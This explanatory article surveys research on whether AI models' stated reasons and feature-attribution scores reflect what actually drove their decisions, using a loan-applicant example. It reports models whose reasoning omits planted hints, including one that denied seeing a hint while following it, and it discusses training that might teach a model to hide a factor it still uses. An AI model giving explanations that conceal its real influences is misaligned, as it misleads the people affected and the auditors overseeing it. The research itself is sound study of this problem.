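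Readers comparing such figures should check how each study defines "faithfulness". *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) defines it as the share of cited claims that their sources support. By that definition, faithfulness rose from 0.45 to 0.58 when the researchers showed a small model 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400. This result does not establish whether the model drew its claims from those sources.

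The rates from the date test also may not apply to the strongest models. Within the Qwen family, larger models tended to answer from memory more often, but the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters. That model was also the only one that regularly objected to the altered source. A much larger model might ignore altered documents more often, or it might point out the conflict nearly every time.

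The best detection signals require the model's word-by-word probabilities with and without the documents, which closed frontier models do not expose. The date test requires only altering the documents and asking again, so a lender that supplies its own files can run it on any commercial model. An outside tester would find it much harder to run on a product that searches the live web, because the tester does not control the pages the product fetches.

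## Do the reasons a model writes match what moved its decision?

A written reason is in one way easier to test than a citation. "Insufficient income" names a factor in Reyes's file, so a tester can change her income and see whether the decision changes. But a model's decision can depend on many features of its input, while the reason it writes mentions only one or two.

In such tests, models often fail to mention things that changed their answers, yet reading a model's explanations helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. Both findings can be true because an explanation can help with prediction without disclosing every influence. Someone like Reyes, who wants to know why her application was rejected, mostly needs disclosure.

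### The tests of 2023

Turpin and colleagues (2023) added text to questions that suggested a particular answer. The suggestions shifted the models' answers significantly, but the step-by-step reasoning did not mention them, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). Later researchers found the same behaviour in models trained specifically to reason at length. Some of these models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but followed the hint.

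Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited a model's reasoning rather than the question. If a model's answer depends on its reasoning, cutting the reasoning short or adding a mistake to it should change the answer. One question stated that 30% of an imaginary people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

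The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, most of which the model could answer without any reasoning. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues caution that reasoning can affect the answer and still be unfaithful, so their tests can only rule out particular kinds of failure. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines the same kind of corruption with measurements inside the model. It uses only questions that the model answered correctly, so it cannot show whether the reasoning behind a wrong answer is faithful.

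*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* reported some of the highest early rates of unfaithful explanations, using a test that inserts words into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions them when the answer changes. In one example, a model had to decide whether a description of a man in a black suit implied "a tall person in a suit". It answered that the description left this open, because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the phrase to "a tall person in a blue suit", the model answered that the two contradicted each other because "a man is not a tall person". Adding "blue" had changed the answer, but the explanation didn't mention it. For one model, the researchers found such an insertion in 59% of test cases. They tried many insertions per case and needed only one to succeed, so the figure measures how often a search finds a failure, not how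 often ordinary explanations fail.

### Comparing what matters with what the model mentions

The nurse example, in which GPT-3.5 favoured the woman but never mentioned gender, comes from Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*. They turned that kind of comparison into a score. For each factor in a question, such as a person's age or wealth, they calculated:

actual effect = average, over the changed values, of KL( answers after the change ‖ answers before it )

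implied effect = share of explanations that present the factor as a cause

faithfulness = correlation between actual and implied effects, across the factors

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. ProvenAI proposed the same measure for documents. A second language model wrote the changed questions, and the researchers collected 50 responses to each version.

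One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements while the rich man checked the oven. The question then asked who was generally incompetent, and "undetermined" was one of the options. These were the results for GPT-4o:

| Factor | Actual effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
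| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation computed directly from these two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also uses information from other questions to stabilize each estimate. Either way, the factor that most affected the decision never appeared in the explanations, while one that had little effect appeared in all of them.

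GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. They attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups. The original answer was sensible, but the explanation didn't mention that the men's wealth had affected it.

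Over 30 such questions, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so these scores don't reliably rank the models. A single score also doesn't show what kind of factor the explanations leave out. GPT-3.5 scored highest, but its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, while GPT-4o's more often left out the effect of safety training. On 30 medical exam questions, all three models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.50.

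### Can an explanation predict the next decision?

The best evidence in favour of written explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Mayne and colleagues ran their prediction test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The test has five steps:

1. A model judges one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another case from the same dataset that differs in no more than two features, such as age and cholesterol.
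3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the new case, and predicts how the first model will judge the new one.
4. The predictor makes another prediction, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer to the new case.

They call the resulting score normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

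If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.82, the gain is 0.07 ÷ 0.25, or 0.28. The predictor was wrong in 25% of cases without the explanations, and they eliminated 28% of those errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered three medical conditions, personal income, employees leaving their jobs, responses to bank marketing, and moral dilemmas in which a vehicle must hit one group of people or another. Averaged over five predictors, the gain ranged from 11.0% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For the commercial models, it was between 27% and 35%, with no clear advantage for the larger ones. Results were similar when the researchers used the Qwen models' step-by-step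 reasoning instead of the explanations written for users.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it doesn't reflect how the first model decided. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
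|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were more useful for prediction than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The advantage is small, however. Explanations from outside models produced roughly 90% of the gain, although those models had no access to how the first model reached its answer. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer. Those reasons may well be accurate, since different models may judge heart disease in much the same way, but a good prediction is weak evidence that a model has reported on its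 own process.

Part of the gain also came from fewer false predictions of change. When the first model gave the same answer to both cases, the predictors wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. The two most accurate predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained only about 5 percentage points of accuracy from explanations, compared with 11 to 12 points for the others.

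Some explanations were much worse than the average. Between about 5% and 15% were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and about 6% to 9% for the commercial ones. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

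Explanations were least useful for the moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so an observer would have done better to ignore its explanations. In the income task, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when the two cases differed in race, sex or age. The risk rose when they differed in education or occupation, which are relevant to income. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models struggled to put complicated judgements into words rather than concealing bias.

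### Why useful explanations can still omit a cause

Suppose a lender's model decides most cases on income and a few on late payments, but always gives "insufficient income" as its reason. An observer who predicts its decisions on 100 similar applications gets 75 right without the explanation and 82 right with it. The explanation removes 7 of the 25 errors, a gain of 0.28, which is about as good as the models that Mayne and colleagues tested. But the 18 remaining errors might all involve applicants like Reyes, whose late payments decided the outcome. The explanation would then be useful on average but omit the deciding factor in all 18 cases.

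A complete explanation can also be useless for prediction. If the model listed every item in Reyes's file that had any effect, without indicating which could reverse the decision, nobody could use the list to predict whether a raise would change the outcome.

The positive result is compatible with the hint experiments because the cases in Mayne and colleagues' datasets contained no planted hints. A model that never discloses hints would therefore not score lower on their test. They also argue that hint experiments are becoming less informative, because newer models are less easily swayed by hints.

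Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many researchers have drawn too strong a conclusion from omitted hints. They added lines such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to questions, and kept the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. In at least 80% of these cases, the reasoning of three small open models did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava accept that this reasoning was incomplete, but they dispute that it was unfaithful, since any short explanation has to leave things out. (The language model that checked for mentions was often wrong about individual explanations. Its errors went in both directions and roughly cancelled out, so the overall rate is more reliable than the individual labels.)

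They offer two main pieces of evidence. The first is that models sometimes mention the hint if they get more attempts. If a model writes n explanations and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen explanations mentions it is:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When hints were attributed to a professor, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hints were hidden metadata or black squares beside the suggested answer, extra attempts made little difference.

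This is not very strong evidence. Suppose 4 of 20 explanations mention the hint. A single explanation has a 20% chance of mentioning it, but a set of eight drawn from the 20 has a 90% chance of including at least one mention. Whenever some explanations mention the hint, this chance rises as the set gets larger. Zaman and Srivastava point out that random disclosure should produce similar growth for all kinds of hint, but growth would also differ if models mentioned one hint fairly often and another almost never. A loan officer also usually sees only one explanation, rather than the sixteen sampled here.

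Their second piece of evidence is better. They separated the hint's effect on the answer into two parts, where p is the probability of the suggested answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

If p were 0.10 originally, 0.30 when only the question contained the hint, and 0.40 when only the reasoning was written under the hint's influence, the direct effect would be 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.30. For the professor hints, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The written reasoning was therefore helping to produce the answer.

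This shows that such reasoning can be a cause of the answer, but a reader still can't see why the reasoning favored that answer. If a remark about late payments led a model to focus on every weakness in Reyes's income, her income would have contributed to the refusal, but she would not learn that the late payments had prompted this focus. Much of the disagreement is about whether to call such reasoning "unfaithful" or "incomplete". It matters more to an applicant whether the omitted factor could have reversed the decision.

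### Supplying what the model claimed was missing

Models often explain a rejection by naming something a candidate lacks. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons by adding the missing fact and asking the model again. The candidates were entries in 2WikiMultihopQA, a question-answering dataset, and were mostly films and people with short profiles.

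In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to say which of two films had the director who died later. It picked an Indian film, *Nootrukku Nooru*, and wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then tried five versions of the question:

| Condition | Sentence added | Profile edited | The model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | None | None | Unchanged |
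| R1 | A date for the director's death | The rejected film | Switched to the rejected film |
| R2 | An irrelevant sentence of similar length | The rejected film | Unchanged |
| R3 | A date for the director's death | A film the model had not mentioned | Unchanged |
| R4 | The same irrelevant sentence | The film it had not mentioned | Unchanged |

The added date was false, but this doesn't matter for the test, because the model's stated objection was only that the profile gave no date. In this case, the stated reason did affect the model's choice.

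The results are less clear across many cases. Rastogi compared conditions by counting the cases where only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate, and the cases where only the second edit did. The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second.

| Comparison | Only the first edit moved the choice | Only the second did | Odds ratio | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
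|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | Yes |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned candidate | 17 | 6 | 2.83 | No |
| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected or the unmentioned candidate | 36 | 9 | 4.00 | Yes |

The first two rows come from three open models choosing among four candidates, and the last from the same models choosing among six. The odds ratio of 3.57 rests on only 32 of about 380 cases, because in all the others either both sentences moved the choice or neither did. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.54 to 8.26. With three other models the counts were 10 and 6, too few to confirm or rule out the effect. The inserted facts also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences. Among the third of cases where the two were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer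 significant.

Rastogi's most statistically secure result is that adding an irrelevant sentence to the rejected candidate changed the choice more often than adding the same sentence to a candidate the model had not mentioned. The rejected candidate is probably the runner-up, so any edit to its profile may be enough to change the choice. A tester who added the missing fact and saw the decision change could easily credit the model's reason with an effect of the edit itself, unless they also tried an irrelevant sentence in the same place. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

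Some false explanations can be identified without questioning the model again. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained what the model said was missing. This figure is approximate because it comes from simple text-matching rules, and it can't be applied directly to job applications. Still, a recruiter who reads that a candidate "has no management experience" can check the CV in a minute, and an error there is a good reason to distrust the rest of the explanation.

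An early version of the text-matching rules used to extract the models' choices recorded a rejected candidate as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses where Rastogi could check it. If this error had not been corrected, six comparisons would have appeared significant instead of four.

### Do random answers invalidate the tests?

In July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argued in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit explanations that language models write about their own decisions. One of their objections is that a model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer does not prove that the tester's edit caused the change.

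Randomness in the models' answers is a serious problem for a test that samples one answer to each version, but much less so for tests that repeat the question, as Matton and colleagues did 50 times per version. Rastogi removed the randomness by having the models always choose the most probable next word, and all 1,264 unedited repeats reproduced the original choice.

The objection applies to Mayne and colleagues, who used only one answer per case, but they also measured how much it matters. They calculated the gain for an ideal predictor that always knows a model's most common answer. Random variation would limit this predictor to 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma. The rest must have other causes, such as incomplete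 explanations or predictors that fail to use the explanations they are given.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that models are sensitive to trivial changes, such as the removal of a comma, which can alter an answer. Rastogi's irrelevant sentences support this point. They also show that researchers can account for this sensitivity by making a comparable edit that should not matter and seeing how often it changes the answer. Mayne and colleagues tried three wordings of their prompt with one model and got gains of 26% to 30%, so their result does not depend much on phrasing.

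Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that a model may ignore the edited input and answer from memory. But they acknowledge that an explanation is suspect if it credits a figure in the input and the answer stays the same when that figure is removed. The exception is a case like the last row of Reyes's table, where a second factor is enough to produce the same decision. Their objections are good reasons to repeat questions, add control edits and change factors together, but not to give up on testing.

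Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that models can report on their own decisions, since a model has no separate record of how it decided. Models' own explanations have a small advantage over outsiders' explanations, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this claim. The advantage appeared even in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out hidden reasoning that they could consult. Herrewijnen and colleagues set predictive tests aside in a footnote and do not discuss them in detail.

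They propose instead that people evaluate a model's reasons as arguments. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of audits. It argues that accountability has always meant judging the account someone gives rather than their unobservable thoughts, so a rationale is worth auditing even if the model wrote it after deciding.

This works for some purposes. A loan officer can check the stated reason against the file and the policy to confirm that refusing Reyes was justified, but can't use that check to tell Reyes whether a raise would get her the loan. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their approach still depends on the tests they criticise.

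### Training could change the explanation without changing the behaviour

Developers can train models to explain themselves better. Mayne and colleagues found signs that explanations from Olmo 3, an open model, become more predictive over the later stages of training. But training that targets the wording of an explanation could make it less informative if the model learns to omit something that still affects its decisions.

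If training discourages certain content in a model's reasoning, the model might disguise that content in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by having a language model reword the reasoning. The original model did about as well with the new wording, so its performance did not seem to depend on anything hidden in the phrasing. However, rewording cannot reveal a factor that the reasoning leaves out altogether.

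Zaman and Srivastava warn that the opposite approach, rewarding models for mentioning influences, might teach a model to mention the artificial hints that researchers plant without disclosing more of the factors that matter in real decisions. Methods that try to improve explanations without retraining the model, such as Luo and colleagues' removal approach, are attractive partly for this reason.

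A well-meaning lender could make its model's explanations less informative. Suppose its reviewers notice that the model sometimes cites old late payments, which the policy tells it to ignore, and they train it to stop citing them. The model might stop using the late payments, or it might keep using them and write "insufficient income" instead. The explanations would look the same in both cases. To find out which it was, the lender would have to delete the late payments from a set of applications and see whether any refusals became approvals.

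## Do feature scores show how a model reached its result?

Some lenders assess applications with a model that takes a table of numbers, such as income and a count of late payments, and returns a risk score. Such a model cannot explain its score in words, but a separate program can calculate feature scores by running the model on altered versions of the application. Researchers call this feature attribution.

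Feature scores have an advantage over written reasons because they come from the model's actual outputs. But someone has to decide what the altered applications contain, and a different decision can give very different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that none is free of assumptions.

### Dividing a risk score between two inputs

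Suppose Dana Reyes applies to a second lender, whose model uses only two facts: whether her income is below $3,000 a month and whether she has any late payments. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 25.

| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $3,000 or more | 10 (approved) | 20 (approved) |
| Income below $3,000 | 30 (refused) | 70 (refused) |

Reyes scores 70, which is 60 points more than an applicant with neither problem. Late payments add 10 points for someone with adequate income but 40 for someone with low income, so it isn't obvious how to divide the 60 points between the two inputs.

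The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing gains among the players in a game, settles this by averaging. An analyst starts with the applicant who scores 10, switches the inputs to Reyes's values one at a time, and records how much each switch adds. The analyst then repeats this in every other order and averages the results for each input.

- If income switches first, the score rises from 10 to 30 and then to 70. Income adds 20 and late payments add 40.
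- If late payments switch first, the score rises from 10 to 20 and then to 70. Late payments add 10 and income adds 50.

Income therefore gets (20 + 50) ÷ 2 = 35 points and late payments get (40 + 10) ÷ 2 = 25, which together make up the 60. For a model with n inputs, the value for input i is:

φᵢ = sum over every set S that excludes i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest count as absent. |S| is the number of inputs in S. The factorials give the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains only the other input, and each case has a weight of one half.

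Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the model's output, absent inputs get zero, and an input's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every combination as it did before. Because 30 inputs have more than a billion combinations, exact calculation takes a lot of computation, and the software usually estimates the values instead.

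Shapley values are easy to misread as predictions. After a raise, Reyes's score would fall from 70 to 20 and she would be approved. Subtracting income's Shapley value of 35 from her 70 points would wrongly give a score of 35 and another refusal. That Shapley value is an average that includes the effect of low income on someone with no late payments, but Reyes has late payments.

### The choice of baseline

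The calculation compared Reyes with an applicant who had neither problem. Researchers call this reference case the baseline, and other choices give different answers.

| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Points for income | Points for late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate income, no late payments | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Low income, no late payments | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Adequate income, late payments | 20 | 50 | 0 |

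An input gets a score of zero whenever Reyes and the baseline applicant have the same value for it. Every row is correct. The middle row, for example, explains why Reyes scored worse than someone with the same income and a clean record. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the choice of baseline heavily influences the result, but the criteria for choosing one can be unclear.

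Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the Shapley formula can be applied to a model in so many ways that the proof of uniqueness is meaningless. They also see the baseline as a way to limit an explanation to things the applicant can change. For example, if a lender gives the baseline applicant the same age as the real one, age gets no points. That would help someone planning to apply again, but it would also hide any effect of age from an auditor looking for discrimination.

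The scores also depend on which output the program explains. It could explain the lender's decision instead of the risk score, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. If it compares Reyes with the applicant who has neither problem, switching income changes the decision in either order, and switching late payments never does, so income gets 1 and late payments get 0. Income therefore accounts for all of the refusal but only 35 of the 60 risk-score points. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that moving between a model's probability, its log-odds and its accept-or-reject decision can change which input ranks highest, and even whether an input counts for or against the applicant.

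### When inputs are correlated

Real inputs tend to vary together, which makes it harder to say what a model would do without one of them. For example, a model might give applicants 60 points for low income and 0 otherwise. It receives each applicant's district but ignores it. Half the applicants have low incomes and live in the north, and the other half have adequate incomes and live in the south. Reyes is one of the low-income applicants in the north.

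The interventional version of the Shapley value hides her income by replacing it with that of an applicant chosen at random from all districts. Knowing her district then leaves the expected score at the overall average of 30, so the district gets 0 points and income gets 30. The conditional version draws the replacement only from applicants who match what is known about her. Everyone in the north has a low income, so knowing her district raises the expected score to 60, and the district and income get 15 points each.

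The title *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) sums up the choice. For anyone who wants to know what influenced the model, the district's 15 points are wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same error in the scores for a simple model of how diabetes progresses. Seven of the model's ten inputs had no effect on its predictions, but the conditional version still gave them points. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes an opposing view, that it is desirable to credit indirect influence. A researcher might, for example, want to know that income is standing in for district. But they could not tell from the district's 15 points whether the model used the district or something correlated with it.

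Two sets of scores can both be called SHAP but follow different versions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but often approximated it by assuming that inputs are independent. According to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025), widely used SHAP algorithms draw replacement values independently, which breaks the links between inputs.

### LIME

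*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced another popular method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME runs the model on many variants of a case with random inputs switched off, then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. The variants nearest the original case count most in the fit, and the formula's weights serve as the explanation. ContextCite applies the same idea to documents.

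LIME can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers also acknowledged that if a model behaves in a complicated way even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that is faithful to it. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if the variants are weighted in one particular way, but LIME's own weights are different.

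Different methods often score the inputs to the same prediction differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median correlation between the methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anyone choosing between two explanations therefore needs a way to test them.

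### Three tests that can disagree

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of tasks for testing explanations of text models, defined two widely used tests. Let s(x) be the model's score for the result being explained and R the set of inputs that the explanation singles out as important:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the score falls when the important inputs are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning those inputs nearly reproduce the score by themselves. If the explanation gives each input a number, the tester uses the inputs with the highest numbers as R.

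Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test of the numbers themselves. The tester makes many changes to the input, uses the explanation to predict how far each one will move the score, and compares the predictions with what happens:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The predicted change is each input's attribution multiplied by how much that input changed, summed over all inputs. Lower infidelity is better.

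To see how the tests can conflict, add a third problem, a high card balance, to an invented lender's model:

| Problems in the file | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Low income | 50 |
| Late payments | 20 |
| High balance | 10 |
| Low income and late payments | 70 |
| Low income and high balance | 55 |
| Late payments and high balance | 80 |
| All three | 90 |

An applicant with all three problems receives two explanations. Explanation A rates each problem by the score it produces alone, which is 50 for income, 20 for late payments and 10 for the balance. Explanation B rates each problem by how much the score would fall if only that problem went away, which is 10 for income, 35 for late payments and 20 for the balance. The top input is income in A and late payments in B.

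| Test | Explanation A | Explanation B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 90 − 50 = 40 | 90 − 20 = 70 | A |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 90 − 80 = 10 | 90 − 55 = 35 | B |
| Infidelity, removing one problem at a time (lower is better) | 642 | 0 | B |

Both explanations describe the model accurately. Low income does the most damage alone, but removing it hardly helps, because late payments and a high balance together do almost as much damage as all three problems. Sufficiency measures whether the named input is enough to produce the result, and comprehensiveness measures whether the result depended on it. "Insufficient income" had the same two meanings in Reyes's first refusal. An applicant who can fix only one problem should follow explanation B.

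Explanation B gets a perfect infidelity score because the test removes one problem at a time, which is how B was calculated. The Shapley values for this applicant, about 36, 33 and 21, have an infidelity of 224 on the same test. But Yeh and colleagues proved that Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity when the tester removes inputs in groups chosen with particular probabilities. A tester can therefore make a method look good by choosing changes that match how it works.

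### What a test has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues proved that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each contradict the other two. In the same paper, they propose a framework that splits any such test into the comparisons it makes, the way it judges the model's response to each, and the way it combines those judgements:

faithfulness = combination, over all comparisons, of the judgement of each response

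They rewrote eight existing tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table describes five.

| Test | Comparisons made | How each is judged | How they are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named inputs | The more the score falls, the better | Average (only one comparison) |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the named inputs | The higher the remaining score, the better | Average (only one comparison) |
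| Infidelity | Change inputs at random, in a way the tester specifies | Squared error of the predicted change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random groups of inputs with baseline values | The fall in the score, paired with the group's total attribution | Correlation |
| Prediction gap on important features | Disturb the highest-ranked inputs at random | The more the score moves in either direction, the better | Average |

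These tests can disagree about the same explanation. If altering an applicant's income made a refusal more likely, the prediction gap would count that in favour of an explanation that named income, but comprehensiveness would count it against the explanation, because it rewards only a fall in the score.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness tests conflict because they specify a shared requirement differently. The requirement is that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour. All eight tests judge explanations by the model's outputs, which suggests a common standard rather than different meanings of faithfulness. The rewritten tests reproduce the original rankings exactly, so the conflicts must come from what the tests define rather than from errors in measuring it.

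They also argue, independently of the framework, that nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing what it asserts, and a list of scores doesn't make that clear. A reader could take the list as a prediction of how the result would change if an input changed, as a ranking of the inputs, or as a way of picking out the few that matter. They therefore call faithfulness incompletely specified and say that the choice between these readings has to depend on the explanation's purpose. They apply this to the notices that US lenders send after refusing credit.

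This second argument is stronger, and explanations A and B illustrate it. The evidence from the eight tests is partly circular because the framework allows only tests that compare a model's outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank would reject that standard because they hold that faithfulness concerns a model's internal workings, though Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to tests that compare outputs.

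### The case that the tests are unreliable

Other researchers take the conflicts as a sign that the tests don't work. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) checked four tests, including infidelity, on models whose workings were fully known. They trained decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no checks, on two sets of 52,000 artificial images. For each image, they built an explanation from the pixels the tree had checked. They reasoned that this explanation was perfect by construction, so a sound test should give it a perfect score. None of the four did, and the best was 30% off. The researchers concluded that current tests are not reliable enough for real use.

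*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a paper on health applications, reaches a similar conclusion. None of the ten tests it covers performed perfectly, and it questions whether anyone can yet rely on such measurements in practice.

The decision-tree experiment is a good idea, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Following the tree's path shows which pixels it checked, but not how much credit each pixel deserves. The researchers assigned that credit using impurity, a measure of how well a check sorts the training images. The infidelity test compares an explanation's numbers with changes in the model's output. Impurity doesn't measure those changes, so an explanation based on it could fail the test even if the test worked perfectly. Some of the 30% may therefore reflect a mismatch between the explanation and the test, the kind of problem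 Shanklin and colleagues describe.

Results on tabular data also vary with the test. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied several checks to explanations of groups of models that fit the same data about equally well. The explanations failed a basic faithfulness check in 6% to 26% of cases and a check for proportional responses in the attributions in 33% to 70%. On a ranking measure where random attributions would score about 0, they scored between 0.29 and 0.71. The attributions therefore contained information about the models, but a single pass rate would be a poor measure of how much.

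The purpose can determine which quantity to measure, but the measurement may still be inaccurate. One source of error affects nearly all of these tests, as well as SHAP and LIME.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Most models need a value for every input, so a program must replace a value rather than delete it. The result may be an application that no real person would submit. Replacing only the age of a 60-year-old, for example, might create a 22-year-old with 35 years of credit history. The model never learned from such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary and may reveal nothing about how it treats real applicants. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) identifies this as a weakness of both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

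Results from DeYoung and colleagues suggest how much deletion alone can lower a model's probability for its answer. On pairs of short sentences, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered that probability by 0.44 on average, while deleting random words lowered it by 0.08. On movie reviews, which are far longer, the drops were 0.19 and 0.06. Random deletion sometimes removes a word that matters, so broken text probably doesn't account for all of the drop it causes. Even so, random deletion on the reviews produced almost a third of the drop that LIME's choices did, which makes a comprehensiveness score hard to interpret without that comparison.

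Several remedies exist, each with a drawback:

- **Realistic replacements.** The conditional version of the Shapley value fills gaps with values that fit the rest of the application. It can credit inputs that the model ignores, and it requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together. If no other applicant in the data shares any of Reyes's exact values, the simplest estimate gives every input the same number of points.
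- **Retraining.** A method called ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the supposedly important inputs from the training data and trains a new model, for which the gaps are normal. But the new model is not the one that made the decision. Without income, it might learn to use the district, and income would then appear not to matter.
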